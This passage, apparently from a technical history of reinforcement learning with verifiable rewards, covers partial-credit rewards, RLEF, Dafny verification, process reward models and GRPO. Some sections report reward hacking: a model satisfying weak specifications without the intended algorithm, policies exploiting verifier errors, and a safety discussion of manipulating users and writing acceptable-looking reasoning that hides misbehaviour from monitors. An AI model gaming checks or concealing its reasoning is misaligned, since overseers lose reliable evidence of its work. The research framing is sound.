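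### Partial credit or all or nothing

A test suite for the leap-year function might check that it returns True for 2024 and False for 2023 and 1900. An all-or-nothing reward is 1 if the function passes all three tests and 0 otherwise, while the simplest form of partial credit equals the fraction of tests passed.

| Program | Tests passed | All or nothing | Share of tests | CodeRL's levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
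| Always returns False | 2 | 0 | 0.67 | −0.3 |
| True if 4 divides the year | 2 | 0 | 0.67 | −0.3 |
| True if 4 divides the year and 100 does not | 3 | 1 | 1 | +1.0 |
| Full rule with a misspelt variable | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.6 |
| Full rule | 3 | 1 | 1 | +1.0 |

Among the wrong programs, the all-or-nothing reward favours only the third, which gets the year 2000 wrong. It earns as much as the full rule, so training doesn't push the policy from one to the other. A fourth test, for the year 2000, would give them different rewards.

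Partial credit also scores the program that always returns False as high as the divide-by-4 rule, which captures most of the idea, and higher than the full rule with one typing error. CodeRL's levels rank these three programs the same way.

Partial credit gives a policy more signal early in training, when successes are rare, but it can push the policy towards the wrong program. Suppose a policy writes the full rule 1% of the time, the constant False 20% of the time, and programs that crash otherwise. A batch of 16 samples has a 15% chance of containing at least one full rule, so under all-or-nothing scoring 85% of batches give no signal. Partial credit gives a signal in nearly every batch, but most of it favours the constant False. The constant earns 0.67 and the full rule earns 1, so the average reward is $0.20 \times 0.67 + 0.01 \times 1$, or 0.14. The expected push towards a program is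 proportional to its frequency times the amount by which its reward exceeds this average, which is 0.105 for the constant and 0.009 for the full rule. Although the full rule has the higher reward, the policy will seldom sample it once it writes little except the constant.

### Several attempts with error messages

A failed test can produce an error message as well as a score. *RLEF* (Gehring, Zheng and colleagues, 2024), developed at Meta, gives those messages to the model. The model has up to three attempts at a competitive programming problem. After each attempt, the program runs on a small set of public tests. If it fails, the results are added to the conversation and the model tries again. The final program receives a reward of +1 if it passes all the public tests and a further set of private ones, and −1 if it fails any. A reply without valid code receives a 0.2 penalty. The private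 tests are necessary because the messages reveal the expected outputs of the public tests, which the model could copy into its next program.

Gehring and colleagues started with the Llama 3.1 models with 8 and 70 billion parameters, which Meta had tuned to follow instructions. These models could already write working programs, so the researchers skipped the supervised warm-up that MIXER, Seq2SQL and CodeRL had needed. They trained each model in two ways, with one attempt per problem or with up to three, and tested it both ways on CodeContests. The table gives the share of test problems solved, always with a budget of three programs.

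| Model and training | Three independent attempts | Up to three attempts with feedback |
|---|---|---|
| 8B, before training | 11.6% | 10.5% |
| 8B, one attempt per problem | 9.9% | 10.9% |
| 8B, up to three attempts | 9.5% | 16.0% |
| 70B, before training | 25.9% | 27.5% |
| 70B, one attempt per problem | 27.3% | 32.9% |
| 70B, up to three attempts | 30.3% | 40.1% |

Before training, error messages barely helped, and both models often resubmitted the same program. Training with a single attempt, the setup closest to the earlier systems, raised the large model's score on independent attempts by only 1.4 points and lowered the small model's. A strong pretrained model and an execution reward were therefore not enough for a large gain here. Most of the improvement appeared when the model could also read the results and respond to them.

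To check that the models were using the messages, Gehring and colleagues swapped the messages at test time for ones from a faulty solution to an unrelated problem. The trained models then repaired far fewer programs. The swap would have made little difference if the models had only been retrying with more varied programs.

Filtered fine-tuning did not produce the same skill. Gehring and colleagues fine-tuned the 70-billion-parameter model on its own conversations that had ended with a correct program, and its test score went from 27.5% to 27.2%. They filtered only once, so it is unclear whether repeated rounds would have helped. The advantage of reinforcement learning also shrank with more samples. With ten submissions chosen from 100 programs, reinforcement learning raised the large model's score only from 50.3% to 54.5%. The researchers attribute the smaller gain to less varied output.

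### Verified programs that miss the point

By 2026 a master's student could run this kind of training with an openly available model and eight GPUs. In an MIT thesis, *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, Tan (2026) trained the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model to write programs in Dafny, a language with a built-in checker that tries to prove that a program meets its specification. The model received a task description and a specification and had to write the program. A verified program earned a reward of 1, a program that compiled but failed verification earned 0.1, and anything else earned 0. A filter gave no reward to programs that altered the specification or switched off verification.

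On 265 validation tasks, the average reward rose from 0.022 to a peak of 0.581. A program that compiled but did not verify earned partial credit of only 0.1, so at least 53% of the programs must have verified at the peak.

Tan then read the model's answers to five validation tasks that the software had logged during training. In one, the specification for a packing problem required only that the result be at least zero, and the model returned 0. In another, the specification included a helper function that computed the required farm area, and the model called it. Dafny's checker correctly accepted both programs, but neither shows that the model could write the intended algorithm. Five tasks are too few to estimate how much of the reward came from specifications like these. Tan concludes that the rising reward does not by itself establish better verification ability.

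The next step was to clean the tasks. A language model rated 2,334 Dafny problems for difficulty, faithfulness to the description and leaked solutions, and Tan kept 1,149. In a new run on these, validation reward rose from 0.003 to 0.247 and then fell to 0.097. Harder tasks also gave the algorithm less to work with. It compares eight programs for the same task, and it learns nothing if all eight earn the same reward. Counting only success or failure, if each program verifies independently with probability $p$, the chance of a mixed group is

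$$1 - p^8 - (1-p)^8,$$

which is 99% when $p$ is 0.5 but only 8% when $p$ is 0.01.

Tan's last training experiment let the model make up to four attempts per task using the checker's messages, as in RLEF. The share of validation tasks verified within four attempts rose from 5.4% to 31.1%. Tan compares this with 9.7% for the single-attempt run, but the 9.7% is an average reward, not a pass rate, and the new run used a different model with 30 billion parameters. Repair remained rare. Of 320 logged validation episodes, 90 ended in a verified program, and 87 of those succeeded on the first attempt. During training, more than half of the episodes with a failed first attempt later collapsed into empty or nearly empty edits.

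## Scoring the steps: learned verifiers and process reward models

An answer matcher or a test suite scores an attempt only as a whole. If a ten-line solution ends in the wrong number, the score doesn't show which line went wrong, and a solution that reaches the right number through bad reasoning passes. From 2021, researchers trained networks to give more detailed scores. A learned verifier predicts whether a solution is correct, and a process reward model is a learned verifier that scores each step.

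Learned verifiers and process reward models differ from the other precursors of RLVR because their scores come from a neural network rather than a programmatic reward. They often learned from labels supplied by a checker, much as AlphaZero's value network learned from game results. But AlphaZero still used the game result as its reward, while some of the projects below used the network's score.

### Ranking a hundred solutions

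*Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021) introduced GSM8K, the set of word problems that STaR and its successors used. The OpenAI team first fine-tuned GPT-3 models to imitate human-written solutions. Accuracy rose so slowly with model size that they extrapolated that reaching 80% would require $10^{16}$ parameters, about 57,000 times as many as the largest GPT-3 has.

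Their alternative was to generate many solutions and pick one. They fine-tuned a generator, sampled 100 solutions to each training problem, and labelled each solution by whether its final answer matched the answer key. A second language model, the verifier, learned to predict these labels. On a test problem, where the system has no key, the generator writes 100 solutions and the system returns the one the verifier scores highest. A generator and verifier with 6 billion parameters each slightly outperformed a fine-tuned model with 175 billion.

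The verifier predicts after every token, and during training every token in a solution gets the whole solution's label. The loss is the squared error, as it was for AlphaGo Zero's value output, and Cobbe and colleagues describe the verifier as a value function over tokens. This version learned more slowly than one that judged only complete solutions, but it ended up more accurate. The researchers suggest that predicting throughout the solution led the network to learn to judge the reasoning instead of memorising answers.

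It is unclear how closely the verifier evaluated the reasoning. A large generator with a small verifier did much better than a small generator with a large verifier, which suggested to the researchers that the verifier often relies on coarse heuristics. Accuracy also rose only up to about 400 samples per problem and then fell. The researchers explained that a longer search eventually finds wrong solutions that the verifier scores highly. If one solution in a thousand is wrong but gets a near-perfect score, a set of 100 samples has a 10% chance of containing such a solution, and a set of 3,200 has a 96% chance.

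### Wrong answers and wrong reasoning

Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, asked whether feedback on individual steps works better than feedback on final answers. At DeepMind, they used a 70-billion-parameter model, again on GSM8K, and measured two error rates. Final-answer error is the share of problems with a wrong answer. Trace error is the share of correctly answered problems whose solution contains at least one wrong step, as judged by human raters. They report trace error separately because bad reasoning behind a right answer is much harder to detect than a wrong answer, which a program can filter out.

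They trained two kinds of learned verifier. For the outcome verifier, every step was labeled by whether the whole solution reached the right answer. For the process reward model, annotators marked the first major mistake, meaning a step that gives incorrect information or that the solver would have to undo to reach a correct solution. Steps before the mistake counted as correct, and that step and all later ones as incorrect. After dropping about 20% of the data because of unreliable annotators and ambiguous problems, they had 9,856 step labels on 1,560 solutions.

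In the table, "answer filtering" means starting with a model that has five worked examples in its prompt and training it on solutions that reach the right answer, as in STaR. Every system chose its solution from 96 samples.

| Training of the policy | How the system chose a solution | Final-answer error | Reasoning error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer filtering | majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Imitation of human solutions | majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
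| Answer filtering | outcome verifier | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Imitation | outcome verifier | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Imitation | process reward model | 14.1% | 3.5% |
| Imitation, then outcome verifier as reward | outcome verifier | 12.7% | 3.4% |
| Imitation, then process reward model as reward | process reward model | 12.9% | 3.8% |

Answer filtering and imitation gave almost the same final-answer error, but with filtering, solutions that reached the right answer contained many more wrong steps. One question asks how many face masks a man uses in two days if he uses six a day. The model wrote that "there are 2 days in a day", then multiplied six by two and gave the correct answer, 12.

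The outcome verifier did nearly as well as the process reward model without any human step labels. On held-out steps, its predictions agreed with the human step labels 85% of the time, but with outcome labels, the kind it was trained on, only 77% of the time. Uesato and colleagues suspect that the network finds it easier to recognise a correct step than to work out the answer. They warn that this may be specific to mathematics, where wrong steps seldom lead to right answers. The reasoning error rates are noisy because they come from 200 problems per model and the raters often disagreed. The 3.5% in the table would be 0.5% if both raters had to find a mistake and 6.5% if one was enough, so the last four rows do not establish a ranking on reasoning.

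### 800,000 human labels

Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) at OpenAI ran a larger test in *Let's Verify Step by Step*. They used a version of GPT-4 that had not been trained with reinforcement learning, the harder competition problems of the MATH benchmark, and far more labels. People marked each step of a solution as positive, negative or neutral and stopped at the first mistake. The resulting dataset, PRM800K, has about 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems.

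To make good use of this labour, the team mostly showed people solutions that the current process reward model rated highly but that had a wrong answer. The model's rating had to be wrong for at least one step in each. In a smaller simulation, choosing solutions this way rather than at random made the labels about 2.6 times as useful.

The score of a solution is the probability that every step is correct, computed as the product of the step scores. Ten steps at 0.98 each give 0.82. A single doubtful step is enough to make the score low. Nine steps at 0.99 and one at 0.30 give 0.27, even though the average step score is 0.92.

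The team sampled up to 1,860 solutions per problem, and the one the process reward model chose was correct on 78.2% of 500 test problems. An outcome verifier did only slightly better than a majority vote, and the process reward model's lead over both grew with the number of samples. On 234 questions from exams newer than GPT-4's training data, with 100 samples each, accuracy was 72.9% with the process reward model, 63.8% with the outcome verifier and 61.3% with majority voting.

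That comparison wasn't quite fair, because the two verifiers had learned from different solutions. Lightman and colleagues therefore trained small verifiers on identical solutions, using the large process reward model instead of humans to label them. Step labels beat outcome labels at every dataset size. A few step labels also gave similar performance to many outcome labels, which could explain the near-tie on GSM8K.

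### Labels from continuations

Human step labels are expensive, and Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Math-Shepherd*, replaced them with an automatic procedure. They define the quality of a step as its potential to lead to the right answer, an idea they took from Monte Carlo tree search. A language model called the completer finishes the solution $N$ times from that step, and a program compares the answers $a_1, \dots, a_N$ with the key $a^*$. The soft label is the share of continuations that succeed, and the hard label is 1 if any of them does:

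$$y^{\text{soft}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}[a_j = a^*], \qquad y^{\text{hard}} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if some } a_j = a^*, \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

In an invented problem, a baker makes 5 trays of 12 rolls and sells three quarters of them at $2 each, earning $90. A model's solution goes wrong at the second step, where it computes the quarter she keeps instead of the three quarters she sells. Sampling eight continuations from each step might give the following labels.

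| Step | Outcome label | Human step label | Successful continuations | Soft label | Hard label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 × 12 = 60 rolls | 0 | correct | 7 of 8 | 0.875 | 1 |
| She sells 60 ÷ 4 = 15 rolls | 0 | incorrect | 1 of 8 | 0.125 | 1 |
| She earns 15 × 2 = 30 dollars | 0 | incorrect | 0 of 8 | 0 | 0 |

The outcome label marks every step as wrong, including the sound first step. The soft labels show that the mistake is in the second step, where the success rate drops sharply. The hard label marks that step as correct because one continuation fixed the error and reached the right answer.

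Lucky recoveries like this make hard labels worse as $N$ grows. If the completer recovers from a bad step 5% of the time, the step has a 19% chance of passing with four continuations, 34% with eight and 96% with 64. Wang and colleagues judged 160 steps themselves and found that hard labels agreed with them 86% of the time with four continuations, and less often with more. They still trained the published model on hard labels from eight continuations, because hard labels fit standard language-model software and they saw no substantial difference in the resulting verifiers.

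In Go, the soft label would be the value of a position, the expected result if the current policy plays on from there. On AlphaGo Zero's scale from −1 to +1, a success rate $p$ becomes $2p - 1$, and the baker's three steps score 0.75, −0.75 and −1. But AlphaGo Zero had one result for each position it visited and relied on the network to average over similar positions. Math-Shepherd plays out each position several times, as Go programs did before they had value networks. Eight continuations give a rough estimate of the success rate, with a standard error of 0.18 when the true rate is one half. Labelling also took a lot of compute. The team labelled about 440,000 solutions, which would take nearly 18 million continuations if solutions averaged five steps.

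A value also differs from a judgement of correctness, since a true statement gets a low label if it opens a line of argument too hard for the completer. *OVM, Outcome-supervised Value Models for Planning in Mathematical Reasoning* (2023) similarly argues that a verifier that checks only whether the existing steps are right can overlook where an unfinished solution is heading. A search needs that information to choose which solution to continue.

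When used to choose among 256 solutions per problem from a 70-billion-parameter LLaMA 2 model, Math-Shepherd's verifier reached 44.5% accuracy on the 500 MATH problems the OpenAI team had used, compared with 40.4% for an outcome verifier and 39.4% for majority voting. It also beat a verifier trained on PRM800K. This doesn't show that automatic labels are more accurate than human ones, because PRM800K's labels are for GPT-4's solutions, not LLaMA's, and Math-Shepherd's dataset was four times as large.

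### Choosing samples and training on the score

A verifier used only to choose among samples does not change the policy, so its errors matter only when the policy happens to generate a solution that exploits them. When its score is used as the reward, training makes high-scoring solutions more likely, including those scored highly by mistake, so solutions that exploit the verifier's errors can go from rare to common.

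Learned rewards worked well when training against them was limited, as in Uesato and colleagues' experiments with expert iteration. They used the outcome verifier to choose the highest-scoring of 96 complete solutions, and the process reward model to choose the highest-scoring of 96 candidates for each next step. Final-answer error, measured with a single greedy answer per problem, fell from 41.1% after imitation to 31.2% with the outcome verifier and 34.4% with the process reward model. Training on solutions that passed the answer matcher gave 35.0%. Both learned scores may have led to lower error than the matcher because they also rejected right answers with bad reasoning. But the researchers ran only five rounds and kept the one with the lowest test error. This gave the policy little chance to exploit the verifier, and selecting by test error makes the results look slightly better than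 they should.

Wang and colleagues used PPO (proximal policy optimization), a policy gradient method, and gave a reward after every step. A penalty kept the policy close to its starting point.

| Mistral-7B, one greedy answer per problem | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 77.9% | 28.6% |
| Rejection sampling fine-tuning | 79.0% | 29.9% |
| PPO, outcome verifier's score at the end | 81.8% | 31.3% |
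| PPO, Math-Shepherd's score at each step | 84.1% | 33.0% |

Step scores beat a single learned score at the end. The table doesn't include PPO with the answer matcher's output as the reward, so the experiment doesn't show that learned step scores beat a programmatic outcome reward under the same algorithm.

PPO training also made the verifier less useful for choosing among the policy's samples. Before PPO, choosing among 256 samples with Math-Shepherd gave 37.3% on MATH, compared with 35.1% for majority voting. After PPO, Math-Shepherd gave 41.1% and majority voting 42.3%, although Math-Shepherd stayed ahead on GSM8K. The researchers think the original verifier was too weak for the improved policy. The verifier stayed fixed as the policy improved, whereas the value network in Go kept learning from new games.

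### The safety argument for supervising steps

Some researchers wanted to reward steps for a different reason. They thought rewarding results might be dangerous. The research organisation Ought (2022) described a spectrum of machine learning systems. At one end, developers optimise a whole system for its final results. At the other, they break the task into steps they understand and supervise each one. A business adviser trained on results would learn from long-term returns which trades and hires had looked good in hindsight, whereas one trained on steps would imitate decisions that look good in advance to a human supervisor who has evaluated them thoroughly with AI tools. According to *Thoughts on process based supervision*, the writer Holden Karnofsky, who took up the idea, credited it mainly to Paul Christiano. It is now also called MONA, for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval".

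Uesato and colleagues start from the claim that measures of results are imperfect stand-ins for what people want. An assistant trained on reported satisfaction, for example, might steer its users towards preferences that are easier to satisfy, and more capable agents might take control of the feedback itself. The researchers acknowledge that grade-school mathematics hardly tests this claim, because wrong steps usually hurt the result, whereas manipulation can improve a satisfaction rating.

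Another claim is that approving individual steps removes the incentive to change the user's preferences. If a supervisor rates an action on its own merits, a later change in those preferences can't alter the action's reward, so training doesn't favour actions for causing such a change. This holds only if the rating ignores results. Math-Shepherd labels individual steps, but it bases each label on whether continuations from that step reach the right answer, so a step that led there by illegitimate means would still earn a high label.

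People must also be able to tell good steps from bad ones. A program can score a chip layout by its power consumption and area, but judging each design decision takes an expert. Ought sees relying on human judgement as an advantage in long-range forecasting, policy decisions and theoretical research, where developers have no results to train on. Supervisors in those fields may need considerable help to judge steps well.

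When the steps are written reasoning, the argument also assumes that the text reflects how the model reached its answer. Uesato and colleagues caution that it may not, because most of the reasoning may happen inside the network. Approving the text could then improve what the model writes without improving how it reaches its answers.

The last premise concerns adoption, since competition may lead developers to avoid safer methods that perform worse. Safety researchers call this loss of performance an alignment tax. Lightman and colleagues argue that process supervision has a negative alignment tax, because their process reward model was both the safer kind and the more accurate one. But they never trained the generator on its scores. They showed that step labels produce a better reward model for choosing among finished solutions, and did not test whether a policy trained on that model's scores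 would be more capable or safer. They describe such training as a natural next step and say it is unknown how far their result extends beyond mathematics.

### Objections to learned step scores

People cannot read every step of millions of attempts, so in practice a network scores the steps instead. *VeriGate* (2026) warns that a policy trained directly on such a network's scores can exploit its systematic errors without reasoning any better. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) objects that process reward models make step-level rewards opaque and open to gaming, problems that RLVR had removed from the final reward. DeepSeek-R1's developers kept neural reward models out of its reasoning training partly because of the risk of exploitation.

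Scoring steps also requires deciding where each step begins and ends. The OpenAI team trained their generator to put each step on a new line, but a model that reasons freely may backtrack or spread one inference over several paragraphs.

Process reward models typically fail to generalise to problems harder than those in GSM8K and MATH, and do worse than language models prompted to criticise each step, according to findings cited in *Step-Wise Formal Verification for LLM-Based Mathematical Problem Solving* (2025). *BioPRM* (2026) names two benchmarks that expose such limits, ProcessBench and PRMBench, but still trains its own step verifier for biological protocols. Other work still uses learned step scores in training. In *PRO-Step* (2026), a model that explains its verdict on each step guides a tree search, which supplies preference pairs for training a system that retrieves documents.

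Another objection, which applies even to an accurate grader, is that a model rewarded for acceptable-looking reasoning may learn to write such reasoning whatever it is doing. People who read the chain of thought to detect misbehaviour would then lose their evidence. This is the case for hiding the chain of thought from graders. OpenAI wrote in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, that its automated graders do not see it. The safety argument of 2023 recommended the opposite, rewarding a chain of thought that people endorse.

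### Step rewards computed by code

Code can score steps without a neural network if the task has enough structure. Proof assistants have always worked this way. Lean, for example, rejects an invalid tactic at once. *Verifiable Process Rewards for Agentic Reasoning* (Yuan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) extended the idea to three puzzles by using programs that solve them to check each step. A move earns +1 if the solver ranks it best or tied for best, 0 if it is any other legal move, and −1 if it is illegal.

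In Sokoban, where the player pushes boxes onto targets, the solver marks every first move on a shortest path to the solution as preferred. In Sudoku, the preferred moves are correct entries in the cells with the fewest remaining possibilities, and a wrong entry earns −1. In Minesweeper, the solver lists every arrangement of mines consistent with the visible clues. If four arrangements remain and a cell holds a mine in one of them, the risk is 25%. If another cell has no mine in any of the four, revealing it earns +1 and revealing the risky cell earns 0.

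At each position the policy, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, writes four responses, and training subtracts their average reward from each one's reward. Rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 0 become 0.75, −0.25, −0.25 and −0.25. The program then plays one of the best-scoring moves and repeats this from the next position. The table gives the share of puzzles solved. GRPO, a policy gradient method, compares complete attempts and here used only the final result. VinePPO estimates each position's value from three continuations, much as Math-Shepherd does.

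| Method | Sokoban | Sudoku | Minesweeper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 5.2% | 0.0% | 0.2% |
| GRPO, outcome reward | 12.2% | 29.0% | 4.2% |
| VinePPO, value from continuations | 6.8% | 0.0% | 3.0% |
| Coded step rewards | 28.4% | 80.6% | 32.6% |
| The solver itself | 100% | 100% | 78.6% |

VinePPO probably failed on Sudoku because the untrained model solved none of its test puzzles, so nearly all continuations would have failed, whatever the quality of the move before them. A solver can distinguish good moves from bad ones even when the policy can't finish the puzzle.

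The gains are large, but the methods did not use equal amounts of computation, and the reported variation covers repeated tests, not repeated training runs. The reward also requires a program that already solves the task, not just a rule for winning, and it favours that program's method. A Sokoban move that leads to a slower solution earns 0, while in Go any winning game earns the full reward. The researchers did not test whether imitating the solver directly would have worked as well. The solver must also be reliable. When the researchers randomly swapped the labels of 20% of legal moves, success on Sokoban fell from 28.4% to 14.6%.

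The code scores only the move, not the chain of thought, so the reward doesn't directly push the model to make its reasoning look acceptable. Some of the benefit carried over to other tasks. A model trained on mathematics alone averaged 49.3% on seven reasoning benchmarks. Adding the three games to its training raised the average to 51.3% with outcome rewards for the games and 52.8% with step rewards.

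Customer service has no solver to supply reference actions, so for tests in that field the team used a stronger language model, DeepSeek V4 Flash. Code compared the policy's tool calls with these actions, but a semantic matcher had to judge the policy's messages, so the reward was no longer fully programmatic. On unseen airline tasks, the method's success rate was 46.4%, compared with 34.8% for GRPO.

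*Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* takes a narrower approach that needs no solver. Each building block of a program has declared input and output types, and code checks every step against them. This check can catch a step that returns text where a number belongs, but not one that returns the wrong number.

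## Was the training algorithm new?

When OpenAI announced its o1 models in September 2024, it said that it had used large-scale reinforcement learning to train them to reason in a long chain of thought, and that their accuracy rose with more training and with more reasoning time per question. It did not publish the algorithm or the reward. *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning* (Xiong, Yao and colleagues, 2025) describes o1 as trained mainly on rewards from a checker, which is consistent with OpenAI's disclosures but not confirmed by them.

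*DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) covers two models, both trained with GRPO (group relative policy optimization), an algorithm that the company DeepSeek had introduced a year earlier. R1-Zero learned to reason by reinforcement learning alone, while R1, the released product, went through several more stages. DeepSeek published a detailed description of the training in January 2025, and a peer-reviewed version appeared in *Nature* later that year.

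### How GRPO weights right and wrong answers

Language model developers had mostly used PPO, which trains a value network alongside the policy and reinforces each token according to whether the outcome was better or worse than the network predicted. The value network is usually about as large as the policy, so it takes a lot of memory. In *DeepSeekMath*, Shao, Wang and colleagues (2024) replaced its prediction with the average reward of several responses to the same question.

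For each question, the policy writes a group of $G$ responses, which earn rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$. The advantage of response $i$ is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{\sigma_r},$$

where $\mu$ is the average of the group's rewards and $\sigma_r$ is their standard deviation. Every token in the response gets the advantage as its weight in the policy gradient.

Suppose the policy generates eight responses and two are correct. A correct answer gets a reward of 1 and a wrong one gets 0. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{0.25 \times 0.75}$, or 0.433. Each correct response gets an advantage of $0.75/0.433$, about +1.73, and each wrong one gets $-0.25/0.433$, about −0.58. Filtered fine-tuning on the same eight responses would give the two correct ones a weight of 1 and the others a weight of 0.

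| Correct responses out of eight | GRPO weight, correct | GRPO weight, wrong | Filtering weight, correct | Filtering weight, wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 | 1 | 0 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 | 1 | 0 |
| 8 | 0 | – | 1 | – |

If all eight responses are wrong, every reward equals the mean and GRPO's formula gives zero divided by zero. Implementations avoid this by adding a tiny constant to the standard deviation, as *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) notes. Every advantage is then 0, so the rewards for that question provide no training signal, and neither does filtering. When all eight are right, every advantage in GRPO is again 0, but filtering trains on all the responses.

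For a single question, the two methods push in the same direction on average. If the policy solves a question with probability $p$, the expected GRPO update with a large group is

$$\frac{\nabla p}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}},$$

while filtering, read as a policy gradient, gives $\nabla p$. Only the weight of each question relative to the others changes. When $p$ is 1%, GRPO multiplies the question's contribution by about 10. The expectation-maximisation objective behind ReST-EM would multiply it by 100. With small groups this matters less than it seems, since most of them will contain no correct response.

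GRPO takes its other parts from PPO. A policy usually makes several updates on one batch of responses, and by the later updates it is no longer quite the policy that wrote them. Let $\rho$ be a token's current probability divided by its probability when the response was written. Training maximises

$$\min\big(\rho A,\ \text{clip}(\rho,\, 1-\varepsilon,\, 1+\varepsilon)\,A\big),$$

where clipping limits $\rho$ to the range shown. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.2, a token with a positive advantage gets no further push once its probability has risen by 20%, and a token with a negative advantage gets none once its probability has fallen by 20%. A separate penalty keeps the policy close to a reference model. Lambert describes GRPO as a PPO-inspired algorithm with a very similar loss, which developers often run with many more samples per prompt because each response is judged only against the others in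 its group.

DeepSeek's own tests suggest that dropping the value network saved resources more than it improved learning. On MATH problems, with a 16-billion-parameter model, PPO did considerably worse than GRPO when the parameter $\lambda$ was at its default of 0.95, but came close to it after tuning. At the default, PPO assigns credit partly by using the value network's intermediate forecasts. At 1, the best setting reported, it compares the actual final reward with the forecast, which is closer to what GRPO does. Guo and colleagues argue that such forecasts are especially hard for long reasoning, because the model may later revise or contradict what it has written.

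GRPO's first results used rewards from a learned reward model rather than a programmatic check. Shao and colleagues trained the reward model on labels from an answer matcher, following Math-Shepherd. They sampled 64 responses of up to 1,024 tokens for each question, and GRPO raised their 7-billion-parameter model from 82.9% to 88.2% on GSM8K and from 46.8% to 51.7% on MATH.

### DeepSeek-R1-Zero

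For R1-Zero, DeepSeek replaced the reward model with code. An answer matcher scored mathematics, and a suite of tests scored programs. The model also earned an equally weighted format reward for putting its reasoning between a pair of markers.

R1-Zero started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, a pretrained model with 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active for any one token. Most earlier projects had first fine-tuned their models on human solutions, and RLEF had started from models tuned to follow instructions, but R1-Zero had neither kind of tuning. Guo and colleagues skipped the supervised stage because they suspected that human solutions, which often leave out reflection and checking, would limit what the model explored. They used a short prompt template that instructed the model to reason first and then answer, with no worked examples.

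Each training step used 32 questions, with 16 responses to each. Over 10,400 steps, average accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition with whole-number answers, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Taking the most common answer among 16 responses raised accuracy to 86.7%. The model also reached 95.9% on a 500-problem subset of MATH and did better than about 80% of human competitors on Codeforces, a programming contest site.

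The responses grew longer throughout training, although the model was not directly rewarded for length. The model increasingly checked its work and tried alternative approaches, and its use of the word "wait" rose suddenly at one point. At step 8,200, the team doubled the limit on response length from 32,768 tokens, and both accuracy and length then jumped.

R1-Zero's answers were hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese, so for R1 the team started again with a few thousand readable examples. This table shows the AIME score at each stage.

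| Model | Latest training stage | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | reinforcement learning from the base model | 77.9% |
| R1, first checkpoint | fine-tuning on readable examples | 59.0% |
| R1, second checkpoint | reinforcement learning on reasoning | 74.0% |
| R1, third checkpoint | fine-tuning on filtered solutions and general data | 78.1% |
| R1, final | reinforcement learning with coded and learned rewards | 79.8% |

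Training with and without the supervised stage gave similar results, so leaving the stage out was possible but gave no clear advantage. Training for the third checkpoint also still included rejection sampling fine-tuning, a method used in 2023 with weaker models. The team sampled solutions from a model trained by reinforcement learning, kept about 600,000 correct ones, and fine-tuned on them. Some of these problems had no answer that code could match, so a language model compared the solution with the reference answer.

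DeepSeek also tried Monte Carlo tree search, which AlphaZero had used to produce training targets, but abandoned it. Guo and colleagues report that text has far more possible continuations than a board game and that they struggled to train a value model accurate enough to guide the search. R1-Zero instead does something like a search within a single response, where it can detect a mistake and start again.

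### Online updates and penalties for wrong answers

Two features of GRPO could explain why it succeeded where STaR had made only modest gains. GRPO trains the policy on responses it has just generated, instead of training in separate rounds as STaR did. It also makes wrong answers, which STaR discarded, less likely.

Neither feature was new. AlphaGo's second training stage, in 2016, updated the policy on games it had just played and gave every move in a lost game a weight of −1. CodeRL subtracted the reward of a comparison program in 2022, and TRICE lowered the probability of wrong solutions in 2023. RLOO, a method that Xiong and colleagues trace to work from 2019, already compared several samples for the same input. Either feature could still have made the difference once researchers applied it to language models, and several experiments bear on whether it did.

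Shao and colleagues tested online sampling on a 1.3-billion-parameter model. They compared filtering solutions sampled once, before training, with filtering solutions sampled from the current model as it changed. The two methods did about equally well early in training, because the current model still resembled the original and the samples hardly differed. Later, sampling from the current model was clearly better.

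In the same experiment, GRPO outperformed online filtering, but GRPO used the learned reward model while the filter used the answer matcher. Because the two runs differed in their reward as well as their algorithm, the comparison does not isolate the effect of penalties.

Havrilla, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Teaching Large Language Models to Reason with Reinforcement Learning*, compared PPO with a form of expert iteration in which the expert was only a filter. Each round sampled 96 solutions per question, kept the distinct correct ones, and fine-tuned the original pretrained model on them. Unlike GRPO, this method updated the model in large rounds and ignored incorrect solutions. The table shows accuracy on GSM8K for two Llama 2 models that had first been trained on human solutions.

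| Training | 7 billion parameters | 13 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Human solutions only | 41% | 48% |
| Expert iteration | 48% | 53% |
| PPO, reward for a correct answer | 44% | 51% |
| PPO, learned verifier's score as reward | 46% | 51% |

The simpler method scored higher than PPO and needed about as many samples, on the order of a million at most. Its lead was small for the larger model, about two points on a test of 1,319 questions. The settings also differed, since PPO drew only four samples per question and sampled them less randomly.

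Havrilla and colleagues give two explanations. The first is that PPO tends to do well in environments where chance strongly affects the result of an action, whereas adding a given token to a response always produces the same longer response. The second is that the models explored very little. The share of questions with at least one correct answer in 96 samples stopped rising early in training, so PPO had few new kinds of solution to reinforce. Under both explanations, PPO-like methods could still do better on tasks where a model has to try something it rarely does.

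### A closer comparison with filtering

Xiong and colleagues isolated the effect of the penalties more carefully. Their filtering method, RAFT, samples four responses per question from the current model and trains it on the correct ones, so it is about as online as GRPO. They trained two models on about 860,000 mathematics problems, tuned each algorithm's settings separately, and averaged accuracy over three benchmarks.

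| Training | Qwen2.5-Math, 7 billion | Llama 3.2, 3 billion |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23.6% | 13.1% |
| Filtering | 52.3% | 25.9% |
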